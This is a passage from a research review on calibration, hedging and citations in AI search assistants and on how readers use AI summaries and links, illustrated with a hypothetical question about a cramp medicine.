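Most of the models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study tended to broaden their sources' conclusions, and asking for accuracy usually made this worse. This challenges the view that relaying and concluding call for different hedges, which treats relaying as easier because the assistant only has to match its source. The view can still hold if "the clinic says" counts as a claim that needs its own evidence. Before writing it, the assistant should check that the clinic itself made the claim, about the same patients and just as firmly.

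Quoting helps with some of that. If the assistant copies the clinic's words, "velorin may not help in general", it can't lose the caution by paraphrasing. The answer reads a little less smoothly, and the assistant still has to choose the right sentence to quote.

Applying the one-standard view requires knowing how often the assistant reports a page correctly, and the audits show that no single figure fits every case. The 0.9 in the earlier arithmetic is reasonable for a trending search if support from any of the cited pages is enough. For a long medical question, when the reader opens the link beside the sentence, Agnoli and colleagues' results suggest a figure nearer 0.6. An assistant that used 0.9 everywhere would be most overconfident on the questions where a mistake could do the most harm.

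This evidence is fairly favorable to pointing, since the clinic's own page still contains the clinic's caution. But pointing works only if the reader can find the relevant passage. In Venkit and colleagues' tests, YouChat's deep-research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer and left about two-thirds of them uncited. The woman won't read 57 pages about leg cramps, so a link that opened the clinic's report at the sentence saying velorin doesn't help in general would help her far more.

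## Whether models know how sure to be after a search

Any rule about hedging works only if a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If a model is 95% sure of everything it finds on the web, readers learn nothing from its hedges, whether it is relaying a claim or drawing its own conclusion. Experiments suggest that searching makes models more accurate but also more confident in the answers they still get wrong.

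### Measuring the gap

The usual test is to ask a model many questions with known answers and have it state a confidence with each reply. Researchers sort the replies into groups by stated confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with the share it got right. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average of those gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

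Suppose a model answers 100 questions about medicines:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 30 | 15 (50%) | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.13. ECE counts the size of each error but not its direction, so underconfidence in the bottom row raises it just as overconfidence in the top row does.

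A low ECE isn't enough to make confidence useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a model which always states its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated. In the example, it would give "67%" for all hundred answers, which wouldn't help anyone find the wrong ones. Many researchers therefore also report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01.

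### With and without a search

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, put 783 factual questions to commercial models twice, once with web search off and once with it on. All the facts dated from before the models' training ended, so a model could in principle answer without searching. A revision in August 2026 added GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | ECE without search | ECE with search |
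|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Brier scores got worse too, from 0.11 to 0.31 for GPT-5-mini. Kale concludes that access to search makes models overconfident.

The figures don't fit together, though. If a model is overconfident in every group, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, and average confidence can't exceed 100%. GPT-5-mini was right 84.6% of the time with search, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.154. All four models' reported ECEs exceed their limits, though Haiku's only slightly. Reaching those figures would take a good deal of underconfidence, which is the opposite of what the paper describes. The paper also reports that GPT-5 got 418 of the 783 questions wrong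 without search, which is impossible if its accuracy was 75.5%. All four models moved in the same direction, but the figures are weak evidence of how far.

In one of Kale's examples of a failed search, a model had to name the chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016. It searched for "OKF CEO" and named a later one. It may have read the page perfectly, but its query left out the year. By Kale's count, poor search queries caused about half or more of the failures on these questions, while misusing a page that contained the answer caused 11% to 17%. An assistant that based its confidence on how well it had understood the page would miss most of these mistakes.

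Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also right less often when it searched twice (52.2% of the time) than when it searched once (84.3%). Models tend to search again when a question is hard, so the second search probably didn't cause the errors, but it still gives an assistant a reason to hedge.

### Why a search might inflate confidence

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, asked whether every tool has this effect. They ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with no tools, with instructions for using a tool, and after training to use the tool well. The tool was a search engine for trivia and a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, for mathematics.

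They then looked only at questions that the model got wrong in all three conditions, so a change in confidence couldn't come from a change in which questions it missed. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was:

| Questions | No tool | Instructed to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (search) | 86% | 91% | 97% |
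| AIME 2024 (code) | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 (code) | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, while code lowered it to 87%, which is still far too high.

The wrong answers a reader receives now come with more confidence, but that doesn't mean ECE rose. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 15.5% with no tool to 43.1% after training, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy probably shrank.

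Xuan and colleagues think the difference comes from the feedback. A faulty program often crashes or returns an error, which alerts the model to the problem, but a search engine nearly always returns something, relevant or not. On their account, the model treats the search itself as due diligence and takes passages that share words with the question as support for its answer. If so, an assistant that searched for velorin and found five pages mentioning leg cramps might become surer of its answer even if none of them reported a trial.

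The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. The search questions were trivia and the code questions were mathematics, so the subject changed along with the tool. The model also started at 97% on mathematics, which left little room to rise. A better test would keep the questions the same and vary whether the search engine returns a "no results" message when it finds nothing.

The NOVA experiments do support part of it, since irrelevant passages made models more confident even when a good passage was already there. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate. The paper suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify the action instead of criticising it.

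Models may also be overconfident for a reason unrelated to search. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced a model's stated confidence to a small set of components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Altering only the ten most important ones made calibration much better. If other models work this way, a stated "95%" is partly a stock phrase, and a search raises a figure that was already too high.

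### Training models to be less sure

An obvious way to reward a model for honest confidence can make its answers less accurate. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome. At 0% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0 points, the same as a wrong one, so the model can avoid penalties by answering badly and reporting no confidence. When Xuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way, its expected calibration error (ECE) on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

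Their alternative keeps right and wrong answers apart. With confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and positive weights *a* and *b*, the rewards are:

- for a right answer, 1 + *a*(1 − (1 − *q*)²)
- for a wrong answer, −*bq*²

Every right answer now scores at least 1, and no wrong answer scores above 0. If both weights are 1, an answer given at 90% confidence scores 1.99 if right and −0.81 if wrong. With equal weights, the model also gets its highest average score by stating its true chance of being right.

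This reward lowered ECE on Natural Questions to 0.303 and raised accuracy slightly, to 45.5%. On another set of 1,000 questions not used in training, ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192. The improvement carried over when the researchers replaced their fixed copy of Wikipedia with live web search.

The live search also helped the agent that hadn't received this training. Its accuracy on the separate questions rose from 35% to 76%, and its ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.213. Its confidence can't have dropped much, so most of the improvement must have come from higher accuracy. Better search engines may therefore make assistants look well calibrated on average without making them less sure when they are wrong.

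NOVA tries to correct confidence earlier, by having the model judge the passages before it answers. Liu and colleagues compared this with several cheaper methods, and averaging their results over four models and four sets of questions gives:

| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 |
| Ask three times and average the stated confidence | 0.395 |
| Put NOVA's rules in the prompt | 0.350 |
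| Train on answers and confidence levels only | 0.406 |
| Train on judgements of the passages as well (NOVA) | 0.296 |

Asking a model for its confidence three times and averaging the answers barely helps, presumably because all three are inflated. Training on confidence levels alone helped two of the models and hurt the other two. The gain seems to depend on making the model assess its evidence first, which is encouraging if an assistant should explain its doubts as well as state them.

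The benefit remained when an ordinary retrieval program chose the passages from Wikipedia, with average ECE falling from about 0.49 to 0.30. An error of 0.30 is still large, since an assistant with that error could say "90%" about claims that are true 60% of the time. Both training methods have been tried only on small open models and questions with short answers.

### Whether the words follow the confidence

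Assistants mostly write "probably" and "might" instead of percentages, so a well-calibrated number helps only if the wording matches it. In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, publisher and date. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's own tests of five commercial models, hedges and intensifiers ranged from perfectly matching whether answers were correct to indicating the opposite.

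A model's hedges might still be meaningful if it used them consistently in its own way. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the question 20 more times and measured how often the new answers contradicted the sentence. If none did, internal confidence was 1. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over all the sentences in which it used that hedge.

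For one open model, Qwen3-32B, some of the averages were:

| Hedge | Questions about obscure people and works | Spotting made-up answers | Science exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The hedging words are in a sensible order within each column, but the same word reflects different levels of confidence in different columns. The model's internal confidence was higher when it said "possibly" in a science answer than when it said "probably" in an answer about an obscure author. A reader who learned what "possibly" meant from one kind of question would misread it on another.

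Most models' expressions seemed to keep a consistent order of confidence across subjects only when Liu and Cohan included sentences with no hedge. When they removed those sentences, the average rank correlation (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation) fell from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. So a hedge from these models often signals lower confidence than no hedge, but the choice of hedge is much less informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most stable models across subjects, partly because its hedges barely differed in confidence.

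The study hardly measures attribution. The researchers used a second model to pick out the hedges and told it to ignore phrases that mention information, a knowledge base, biographical accounts or historical records. One of the examples they gave it kept "I think" and dropped "the Warcraft wiki says", though another, inconsistently, kept "based on the available information". They wanted phrases that would fit into any sentence, which is reasonable for their purpose. But we therefore can't tell from the results whether a model writes "according to the agency" when its confidence in a claim is high, when it is low, or whenever it has a page to cite.

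### Matching words to internal confidence

A training method from June 2026 tries to bring a model's wording into line with its internal confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, call the match between the two *faithful calibration*, as opposed to the usual match between confidence and truth. Their method works like this:

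1. The model answers a question several times, giving a confidence number for each sentence.
2. The training compares each number with how consistently the model's other answers support that sentence, and rewards a close match. It also rewards correct answers.
3. The model predicts how well its numbers matched. Answers with better-than-average matches count for up to twice as much in training if this prediction was accurate.
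4. Another model rewrites the finished answer, replacing the numbers with suitable hedges.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. The versions rewritten with words instead of numbers scored 0.82 and 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help them. The prediction step mattered most for Qwen3-8B, which scored only 0.51 when trained the same way without it. Neither model became less accurate.

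These experiments didn't involve web search, where faithful wording may be less of a safeguard. If an assistant answers consistently after reading an article, that is evidence of what the article says, but not of whether it is right. A faithfully calibrated assistant could therefore hedge well when it reports what a magazine says about velorin, but still repeat the magazine's mistake as its own conclusion without a hedge.

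### How cautious a conclusion should be

Overconfidence also grows when a conclusion depends on several claims. In the worked example, answers given with 90% confidence were right 80% of the time. If advice about velorin depends on three independent claims of that kind, the chance that all three are true is 73% based on the model's stated confidence, but actually 51%. A 10-point error in each claim becomes a 22-point error in the conclusion, so a synthesis made after a search may need much more caution than the model's stated confidence suggests.

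Developers can correct some of this by checking how often past answers were true, as the one-standard view suggests. If claims stated with 90% confidence were true 80% of the time, developers can treat a stated 90% as 80%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* found that agents' confidence was useful for ranking answers but not as a probability, and it recommends this sort of correction. The correction would have to be based on answers made with search on, preferably to the same kind of question.

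It would also need separate records for reports and conclusions, which these experiments don't provide. They score whether a short answer is right, and none has a model rate both how sure it is of what the page says and how sure it is that the page is right. Advice that weighs one source against another is even less well studied. *DualStake* (2026), which proposes tracking confidence at each step of a long search, notes that calibration in deep-research systems has received relatively little attention.

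Newer models still seem to have this problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models current in spring 2026 were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. Models that reason step by step gave more finely graded estimates. That study wasn't about search. The stronger models in Kale's comparison, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, already have successors that may do better.

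For now, Kale advises developers to combine stated confidence with other signals when search is on, such as whether the sources agree and how good the citations are. An assistant can pass these signals on to the reader. If it says, "Neither page looks at people who take velorin with blood-pressure tablets, so I'm piecing this together," the woman has a reason for caution that doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

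## How people use summaries and lists of links

A caution helps the woman only if she reads it. If the assistant writes "Velorin reduces night-time leg cramps¹" and leaves out the clinic's doubts, she has to click through to the clinic's page to find them. Browsing records suggest she probably won't. But people don't open many pages from an ordinary list of links either, and written answers have some advantages.

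### Clicks in everyday browsing

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) follows 900 US adults who had installed an app that tracked their browsing. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. Pew looked at what each person did next:

| Next step | Visits to pages with an AI summary | Visits to pages without one |
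|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source inside the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Pew couldn't see the results pages people were shown, so it reran the searches in mid-April and assumed the results were roughly the same. It also collected only the first three sources in each summary. If someone clicked a fourth source, or a result that had dropped off the page by April, Pew could have missed the click, so the true click rates may be somewhat higher. Google complained of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks*.

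A more basic problem is that the two columns cover different kinds of searches. Google tends to show summaries for questions, and somebody who types "how tall is Mount Fuji" may need only a number, while somebody who types the name of a newspaper wants its website. The first person would click less often even without a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* applies regression analysis to this kind of browsing data, but it too can show only correlations between summaries and behaviour.

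### Hiding the overview at random

To test whether summaries cause people to click less, researchers have to choose at random who sees them. For *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. A browser extension randomly assigned each of them to one of three groups for two weeks. One group of 396 saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension deleted every AI Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode.

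Because chance formed the groups, they should have contained similar people asking similar questions. The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview, even if it then hid it. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the same kind of search with and without one. In the version they revised in June 2026, the results for those searches were:

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
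|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no click to an outside website | 73% | 54% |

The overviews cut clicks by 39.8%. When Google had no overview to show, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the overviews caused the difference.

The effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google puts more than 87% of them. Overviews lower down made no measurable difference, but Google chooses the position, so those searches may have been unusual in other ways. PPC Land reports that clicks rose by 0.26 per search when the extension hid overviews from people looking for information. Clicks didn't clearly change for people trying to reach a particular site or buy something, but there were few such searches.

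Overviews presumably replace some visits in which people would have read the page. The people whose overviews were hidden stayed on the pages they opened for about as long as everybody else, and returned to the results no more often. Google has said that the clicks that remain are of higher quality, but these findings don't suggest that the lost clicks were mostly from people opening a page, seeing that it didn't help and going back.

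People didn't miss the overviews, either. Over 95% of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure, and the two groups rated Google nearly the same on satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. This is some evidence that users don't need written answers, although their ratings can't reflect errors they didn't notice. Those in AI Mode were much less satisfied, but they had been moved to an unfamiliar product without asking, and many quit or found a way around it.

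In the experiment, 54% of searches still led to no outside website when the overview was removed. If the assistant gives the woman only links, there is a fair chance that she will read the titles and snippets and stop there.

### Links inside an answer

Agarwal and Sen write in their account of the research that sources cited within the overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that share holds for the searches that showed an overview, cited sources received about three clicks per hundred such searches (0.08 × 0.37). That is more than Pew's 1%, but the two studies had different participants and counted clicks differently.

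Chatbot users seem to check sources a little more. A user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people checked references most on ChatGPT, where they clicked them about 12% of the time. They hovered over a reference, which can open a small preview, about 22% of the time. A caution in the preview would therefore reach more readers than one on the linked page, but still a minority.

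People who use AI can click few of the links in single answers and still explore the web. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found in browsing records that people who took up chatbots then visited a broader set of websites, often combining chatbots with ordinary search. These people chose to start using chatbots, so something else in their lives, such as a new job, might explain the change. They could also visit many more sites without opening the one that would have corrected a chatbot's answer.

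### What people learn

Shah and Bender argued that people learn by comparing sources for themselves. Melumad and Yun (2025) tested a closely related claim in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, which reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, participants used either a chatbot or a Google search to research a subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for a friend.

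The chatbot users wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts. This could have been because the chatbot gave them less information, so Melumad and Yun ran a version that removed this difference. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that each of 1,979 participants typed one query and everyone got the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a single summary. Those who read the summary still had shallower knowledge. In another experiment, so did people who used Google's AI Overview, compared with people who used Google's ordinary results.

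Summary readers spent less time learning than people who used web search, and reported learning fewer new things. They put less thought into the advice they wrote and felt less that it was their own. Their advice was also shorter and more like everyone else's. In one experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), they found the advice based on chatbots less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

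These measures don't quite test what somebody knows. A person can understand a subject well and still write a short, careless answer, and these participants had little reason to try hard, since the friend was imaginary and their pay didn't depend on the quality of the advice. The result did hold up in later experiments on subjects that mattered to the participants. The safest reading is that people who combine the information themselves have more to say afterwards and say it in a less standard way.

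Adding links to the summary didn't help. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, Melumad and Yun had about 800 people use a version of ChatGPT that gave web links with its answers, and only about one in four opened any. Melumad writes in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025) that once participants had the summary, they weren't motivated to dig into the sources. She still thinks chatbots are fine for quick factual questions.

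*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) summarises two sets of experiments on political information, in which people in the US and UK learned about as much from chatbots as from Google. In a study of a social science search engine, described in *Report on CHIIR 2026 Workshop on Generative AI and Academic Search* (2026), a summary of the top five results seemed to reduce mental effort and frustration for some users. In an earlier experiment, described in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, people who used ChatGPT for online research reported less mental load than people who used a search engine, but seemed to go into less depth.

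Shallow knowledge may be enough for the woman with cramps, because she needs the agency's warning and doesn't have to write an essay about velorin. A summary can give her that warning at least as well as a list of links can, if the summary includes it.

### Opinions follow the summary

What a summary includes can also change what people think. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and the rest had one at the top or middle of the page that emphasised either benefits or harms. The researchers registered their main predictions before they began, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

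Attitudes moved toward whichever side the summary took, by 0.25 standard deviations for benefits and 0.27 for harms, or about a quarter of the typical spread in people's answers. The effect on one person is modest, but AI Overviews have billions of users.

Summaries about harms also reduced people's support for related policies and their intention to act. Summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either, though the difference between the two kinds could be due to chance. Placing the summary at the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not its effect on intentions or policy support. This increase was clear only for summaries about harms.

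People who knew less about an issue, or who trusted AI more, were more easily swayed by a summary of its benefits. Those who knew less matter most here, because people often look up topics they know little about.

It's reasonable for a reader who knew nothing about a topic to move toward the view in an accurate summary. The worry is about one-sided summaries, since these participants moved toward the benefits or the harms depending on which their summary covered. An answer that relays only the clinic's trial would probably make the woman more favourable to velorin, even with the agency's page listed right below it.

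### Decisions when the answer is wrong

An early experiment shows both the appeal and the danger of written answers. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had 90 people choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. The experiment compared an ordinary search engine, which returned links, with a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences.

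People with the AI tool finished faster, typed fewer queries and enjoyed the experience more than people with links. When the tool's information was right, they chose about as accurately. But the researchers deliberately included a Toyota 4Runner in the last pair, which the tool tended to get wrong. It confused the cargo space with the rear seats up and the space with them folded down, which made the roomier car look smaller, and people relied on the answer too much.

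The tool's figure was correct, but for a different arrangement of the seats. If the answer had included "with the seats up", a careful reader could have caught the error without opening another page.

That was one awkward car, a small sample and a model that is now very old. Møller and colleagues ran a larger test with a more recent model, Gemini 3 Flash. They asked 917 people questions about YouTube videos. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant. For some of this second group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then, in the third, gave plausible wrong answers. For the longer videos, which ran from one to five minutes, the shares of correct answers were roughly:

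| | Watched the relevant part | Didn't watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful AI | 93% | 85% |
| Deceiving AI | 81% | 20% |

The middle row strongly favours AI answers. People who skipped the relevant part of the video did almost as well with the helpful assistant as people who watched it without any assistant. The bottom row shows how people who skipped that part did when the assistant gave bad answers. In that round, people skipped it for about 60% of the questions on longer videos.

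Participants' confidence averaged around 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no AI, a helpful AI or a deceiving one, so the people who were wrong four times in five did not notice any change.

The results in the table are more dramatic than everyday use would produce, for two reasons. Participants chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in general. The assistant also answered nearly every question wrong in the last round, after earning participants' trust over two rounds. A real assistant makes fewer mistakes, but they are scattered among good answers, so people have less chance to notice a pattern.

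### Where the caution has to go

Suppose a thousand people like the woman see "Velorin reduces night-time leg cramps¹", with the clinic's doubts only on the linked page. About ten of them would open a source at Pew's rate, about 120 at the rate for ChatGPT's references, and perhaps 250 if they behaved like the people in Melumad and Yun's experiment with links. These studies measured different things, and the last one counted people who opened any link during a whole research task. Even at the highest rate, about 750 people would never see the clinic's doubts.

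This is good but indirect evidence that an answer has to include any qualification the reader needs. None of these experiments put a warning only on a linked page and then checked who had learned of it. Møller and colleagues came closest, with the right answer in a video that many people didn't watch. The click rates also come from searches and tasks of all kinds, and people may well check more often before taking a new medicine than after looking up a mountain. On the other hand, people who click may not read as far as the warning.

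Whether people heed a caution when they see it is also a separate question. Encouragingly, Spatharioti and colleagues found in a second experiment that colouring the doubtful parts of the AI's answers helped people spot errors and choose better, with little effect on speed or satisfaction.

Readers need the caution just as much when the assistant relays the clinic's finding as when it draws its own conclusion, because most will stop at the answer in both cases. They also need it when the assistant only points to sources. If more than half of searches without an overview lead to no outside website, the assistant should at least choose snippets that contain the warning.

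The median summary in Pew's data was 67 words long, and an answer that tried to include every qualification from every page would bury the warning among details about doses and dates. But the two qualifications that matter most to her fit in 23 words: "In one small trial, people who took velorin had fewer cramps, but the medicines agency says people on blood-pressure tablets shouldn't use it." The rest can be left to the linked pages.

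## What citations and uncertain wording do to readers' trust

A citation can change what people believe even if they never open the cited page. When the woman with cramps sees a small ¹ after "Velorin reduces night-time leg cramps", she may take it as a sign of good evidence, although cited pages often fail to support the sentences that cite them. Experiments suggest that readers trust a statement a little more when it has a citation, whether or not the cited page deserves that trust. It is less clear how readers respond to hedges, especially hedges that express the source's doubt rather than the assistant's.

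### Trust in links that lead nowhere

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines, to 4,927 people chosen to represent the US adult population. They registered their predictions and analysis in advance. Everyone read the same text, taken from Google's AI summaries, but they randomly varied what appeared with it. One group saw only the answer, labelled as AI-generated. Others also got clickable references, coloured highlighting or an explanation of how AI search works. Another group saw the text presented as an ordinary search result.

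After each answer, people rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was. Averaging those ratings gave a trust score from 1 to 7. Compared with the plain AI answer, the scores changed like this:

| What people saw | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| References | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 |
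| Ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |

The effect of references is small, about 8% of the typical spread in people's ratings. The evidence for it is also weaker than it first looks, because the main analysis treats one person's nine ratings as if they came from nine people. Li and Aral also reshuffled the groups at random to see how often chance alone would produce such a gap. It did so about 3% of the time for references and 27% of the time for the difference in trust between AI answers and ordinary results, so the latter difference could easily be luck.

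To test how bad references affect trust, the researchers replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.02, which is consistent with no change. They left two questions out of this comparison because Google's original answers were already faulty. The answer about fighting inflation included ways to fight *deflation* and cited an article about deflation.

This was a fairly gentle test, since the other links still worked and people had to click the bad one to discover the problem. It shows that a link earns readers' trust even when they don't open it, although an unopened link doesn't protect them from errors. It doesn't show that readers would accept a citation they knew to be false.

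### Marking the doubtful parts

The highlighting in this experiment showed what Google Search had found, not how sure the model was. Green meant it had found content similar to the sentence. Orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange highlighting than for answers with both colours.

If people saw the two versions about equally often, that gap means the average drop of 0.16 came almost entirely from orange alone, which lowered trust by roughly 0.33. The two colours together would then have hardly changed trust, although the paper describes both versions as lowering it. No group saw green alone, so the experiment can't show how a signal of high confidence affects trust by itself.

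Some loss of trust was appropriate, because the researchers highlighted claims in orange when there was conflicting evidence online. But the highlighting didn't make people look more carefully. People who saw it spent about five seconds less on each question than people who saw the plain answer, while people who saw references spent about six seconds more.

### Votes for more citations

People also seem to prefer answers with more citations when they ask their own questions. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on a public website where users compared answers from two unnamed assistants, and the answer with more citations tended to win.

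To find out whether good citations explained this, the researchers took about 800 conversations and had a language model split the answers into claims, each paired with the page it cited. The model then read each page and decided whether it supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The researchers counted the pairs of each kind and estimated how each count was related to winning:

| What the cited page did | Relation to winning votes |
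|---|---|
| Supported the claim | Positive (0.29) |
| Was irrelevant to the claim | Positive (0.27) |
| Contradicted the claim | No clear relation |

The numbers are coefficients on a standardised scale. One step up in supporting citations went with about 34% better odds of winning, and one step up in irrelevant citations with about 31%, so users appeared to reward the two almost equally.

The result for contradictions is harder to interpret. Users may not have noticed them, or there may have been too few to measure an effect.

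This doesn't prove that citations caused the votes, because longer answers also won more often and have room for more citations. A vote also doesn't show that the user believed the answer, since they might have preferred it for links that looked useful for later reading.

The "irrelevant" group included some citations that had little to do with the subject, but also claims that the assistant had inferred and that differed subtly from the cited page. These inferred claims are the assistant's own conclusions with a source's name attached. For example, the clinic might have reported that people in a small trial had fewer cramps, and the assistant might write, "Velorin is a good first choice for cramps¹." Readers who trust an answer more because of such citations give the assistant's inference some of the clinic's credibility.

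Interviews suggest why people don't check sources. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people, mostly young, use Microsoft's Copilot. Seeing citations eased their worries about made-up answers, and they often saw no need to open the sources. The students in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* also rarely opened a source, yet they rated most assistants above 4 out of 5 for satisfaction.

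A Copilot user asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. Copilot cited a site called Sage and Thyme Training, and the user first reasoned that addresses ending in .org.uk are usually more legitimate. When the interviewer asked what the site was about, it turned out to teach people how to talk to someone in distress. The user still thought the answer was right, because it sounded logical, but began to wonder whether it was true. Without the interviewer's question, the user would probably have trusted the citation without checking it.

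### Passages, explanations and notes

If people won't open a page, the assistant could show them the relevant part. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this by having 162 people judge AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. An answer might name the technology a study used or summarise its main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

One group checked the answers using the whole article, another using the three paragraphs that a search program judged most relevant, and a third using an explanation written by a language model. The last two columns below aren't in the paper, but they follow from its accuracy and acceptance rates if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

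| Aid | Average time for a correct judgement | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 84% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 98% | 41% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups (86%, 83% and 81%), but they made different kinds of mistakes. People given explanations accepted nearly every answer. Most answers were right, so this did little harm to their overall accuracy, but they missed more than half of the wrong ones. People given paragraphs caught most of the errors but also rejected about one in six right answers.

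The explanations had an unfair disadvantage, though. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had told the model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, but a model free to disagree would probably have done less harm. The result is still a good reason to quote the clinic's own sentence rather than write a new argument for what the clinic meant.

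When the answer was a list or a summary, it was less clear that paragraphs were enough. People with the whole article were more accurate than people with explanations, and possibly more accurate than people with paragraphs. For example, one sentence can contain the agency's warning about velorin, but it takes more than a sentence to show whether five trials agree.

Short notes about an answer's weaknesses can also help readers decide which answer to trust. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), crowd workers chose which of two answers they trusted more, then chose again after reading truthful notes about both. One note said that an answer had no traceable origin, and another said that an answer covered only one aspect of the topic and might miss important points. The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before reading the notes and in 165 after.

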